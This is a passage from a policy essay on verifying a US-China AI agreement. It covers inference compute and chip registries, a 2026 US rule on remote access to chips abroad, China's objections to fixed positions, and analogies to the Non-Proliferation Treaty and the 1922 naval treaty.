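Open models make a training limit less effective, but they also weaken one reason for refusing an agreement, which is the hope of a lasting lead. If others can match a new model within months, such a lead is less likely and advance warning is more valuable. Catching up that quickly depends on companies continuing to publish their models. Developers can also keep their best models private, so comparing released models may understate the real gap between developers.

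The chips that train a model can also run it, and an operator can switch between the two almost instantly. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, such fast conversion makes the two uses harder to distinguish. A state that monitored only training would also miss much of what makes AI powerful, because the number of chips determines how many copies of a model can run at the same time.

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose an open model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and the chips from the worked example reach 10 per cent of their top speed while serving it. A country with 100,000 chips could then produce about 50 million tokens a second, enough to run a million copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each. A country with 1,000 chips could run 10,000 copies. Both countries would have equally capable AI, but the first could use a hundred times as many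 copies for research, business or hacking.

Compute is very unevenly distributed. In May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power of known AI clusters was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China, according to Epoch AI. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners may disclose less. Even if China's true share were twice as large, the United States would still have a considerable advantage in deployment once the two countries' models were equally capable.

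A state worried about deployment would learn more from a registry of chips than from declarations of training runs, because the registry would show roughly how many copies of a model a rival could run, regardless of who trained it. Revealing that capacity would also make the registry more sensitive than the declarations.

### The American chip rule and third countries

Chips in other countries complicate any agreement between the United States and China, because a Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia without importing them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this, which took effect three days later. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power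 to a company based in China or another restricted country. The rule adds up the capacity of linked sites, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting its work among them.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, while The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Both can be right because Nvidia's newer chips are more than twice as fast. At the speed in the worked example, 750 H100 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore applies far below the threshold usually proposed for frontier training, and it also covers inference.

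Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. About 40 other countries already faced such requirements, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if they report monthly. A supplier may thus need a licence to ship chips to a Malaysian company but not to its American competitor in Malaysia.

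The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. A foreign data centre needs American authorisation if it starts using them to provide the restricted access, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must obtain information about a data centre's customers and those customers' owners, and must treat a refusal to provide it as a warning sign.

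These records could show who is renting the chips, which satellite photographs don't. But the records go to American suppliers and the US government, not to China. Chinese companies may also move their work to data centres with Chinese chips, where American suppliers would learn nothing. The rule could therefore improve American monitoring in some countries and reduce it in others.

Host countries have some room to act on their own. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. If Malaysia kept these records itself and gave both rivals the same information, the records would be more useful for joint verification than ones that only one rival controls. It is uncertain whether Malaysia could do this under American pressure. The US Commerce Department has said it may restrict imports from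 countries that tolerate evasion.

The new rule also ended a system of controls from the previous administration that was never enforced. That system included a control on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American policy now focuses more on access to chips than to finished models, so it slows China's use of American compute but does less to stop capabilities from spreading.

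### China's objection to a fixed position

China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and said it contradicted the two countries' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for talks. Bessent was responsible for the AI dialogue, but his department had also helped write the rule, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder whether information they gave him would lead to more restrictions.

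American calls for slower development have met a similar objection. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed pacing frontier AI while also blocking chip sales to China, limiting copying of American models and preventing theft of model weights. The state newspaper China Daily compared his proposal for coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that China Daily saw the aim as preserving American dominance.

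The objection persisted after the leaders met in November. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

A freeze on training runs can preserve the leader's advantage, as state newspapers say, though they have an interest in presenting American safety proposals as self-serving. If two states freeze their largest training runs at 5 × 10^26 and 10^26 FLOP, the leader keeps a fivefold advantage. An equal ceiling would let the follower catch up, so the leader might reject it. The reference case avoids this choice because it sets no ceiling, but the country with more chips and more large runs would still have to declare more.

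### Unequal regimes that formed anyway

Inequality has not always prevented agreement. States agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it favours the five nuclear powers it recognises. Vaynman and Volpe cite historians who stress that the superpowers shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and pressed other states to join. Other historians stress the concessions that weaker states won in return.

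Vaynman and Volpe add that states could tolerate the inspections because nuclear technology had few other uses. West German officials worried about industrial espionage, for instance, but in 1967 they did not mention a risk to other military secrets. They also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

A bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be easier to imagine for AI if the United States and China jointly set rules for everyone else. They could offer access to models and chips in return for inspections, much as the treaty promised help with civilian reactors. But countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still use nuclear technology in power stations and hospitals, while a country that gave up large training runs might worry about losing its say in a technology its whole economy used. Published weights would also be much harder to control than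 plutonium, because anyone can copy them.

The naval treaty of 1922 is a closer comparison for the two leaders, the United States and China. It limited Japan to 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan accepted the ratio when it faced an expensive arms race it expected to lose, but in 1934, after demanding equality, it gave notice that it would leave. China might likewise accept an unequal AI agreement for a time if the alternative were worse, such as much tighter chip controls. A rule that expired after a few years, or changed as China's computing capacity grew, would give China less reason to leave early.
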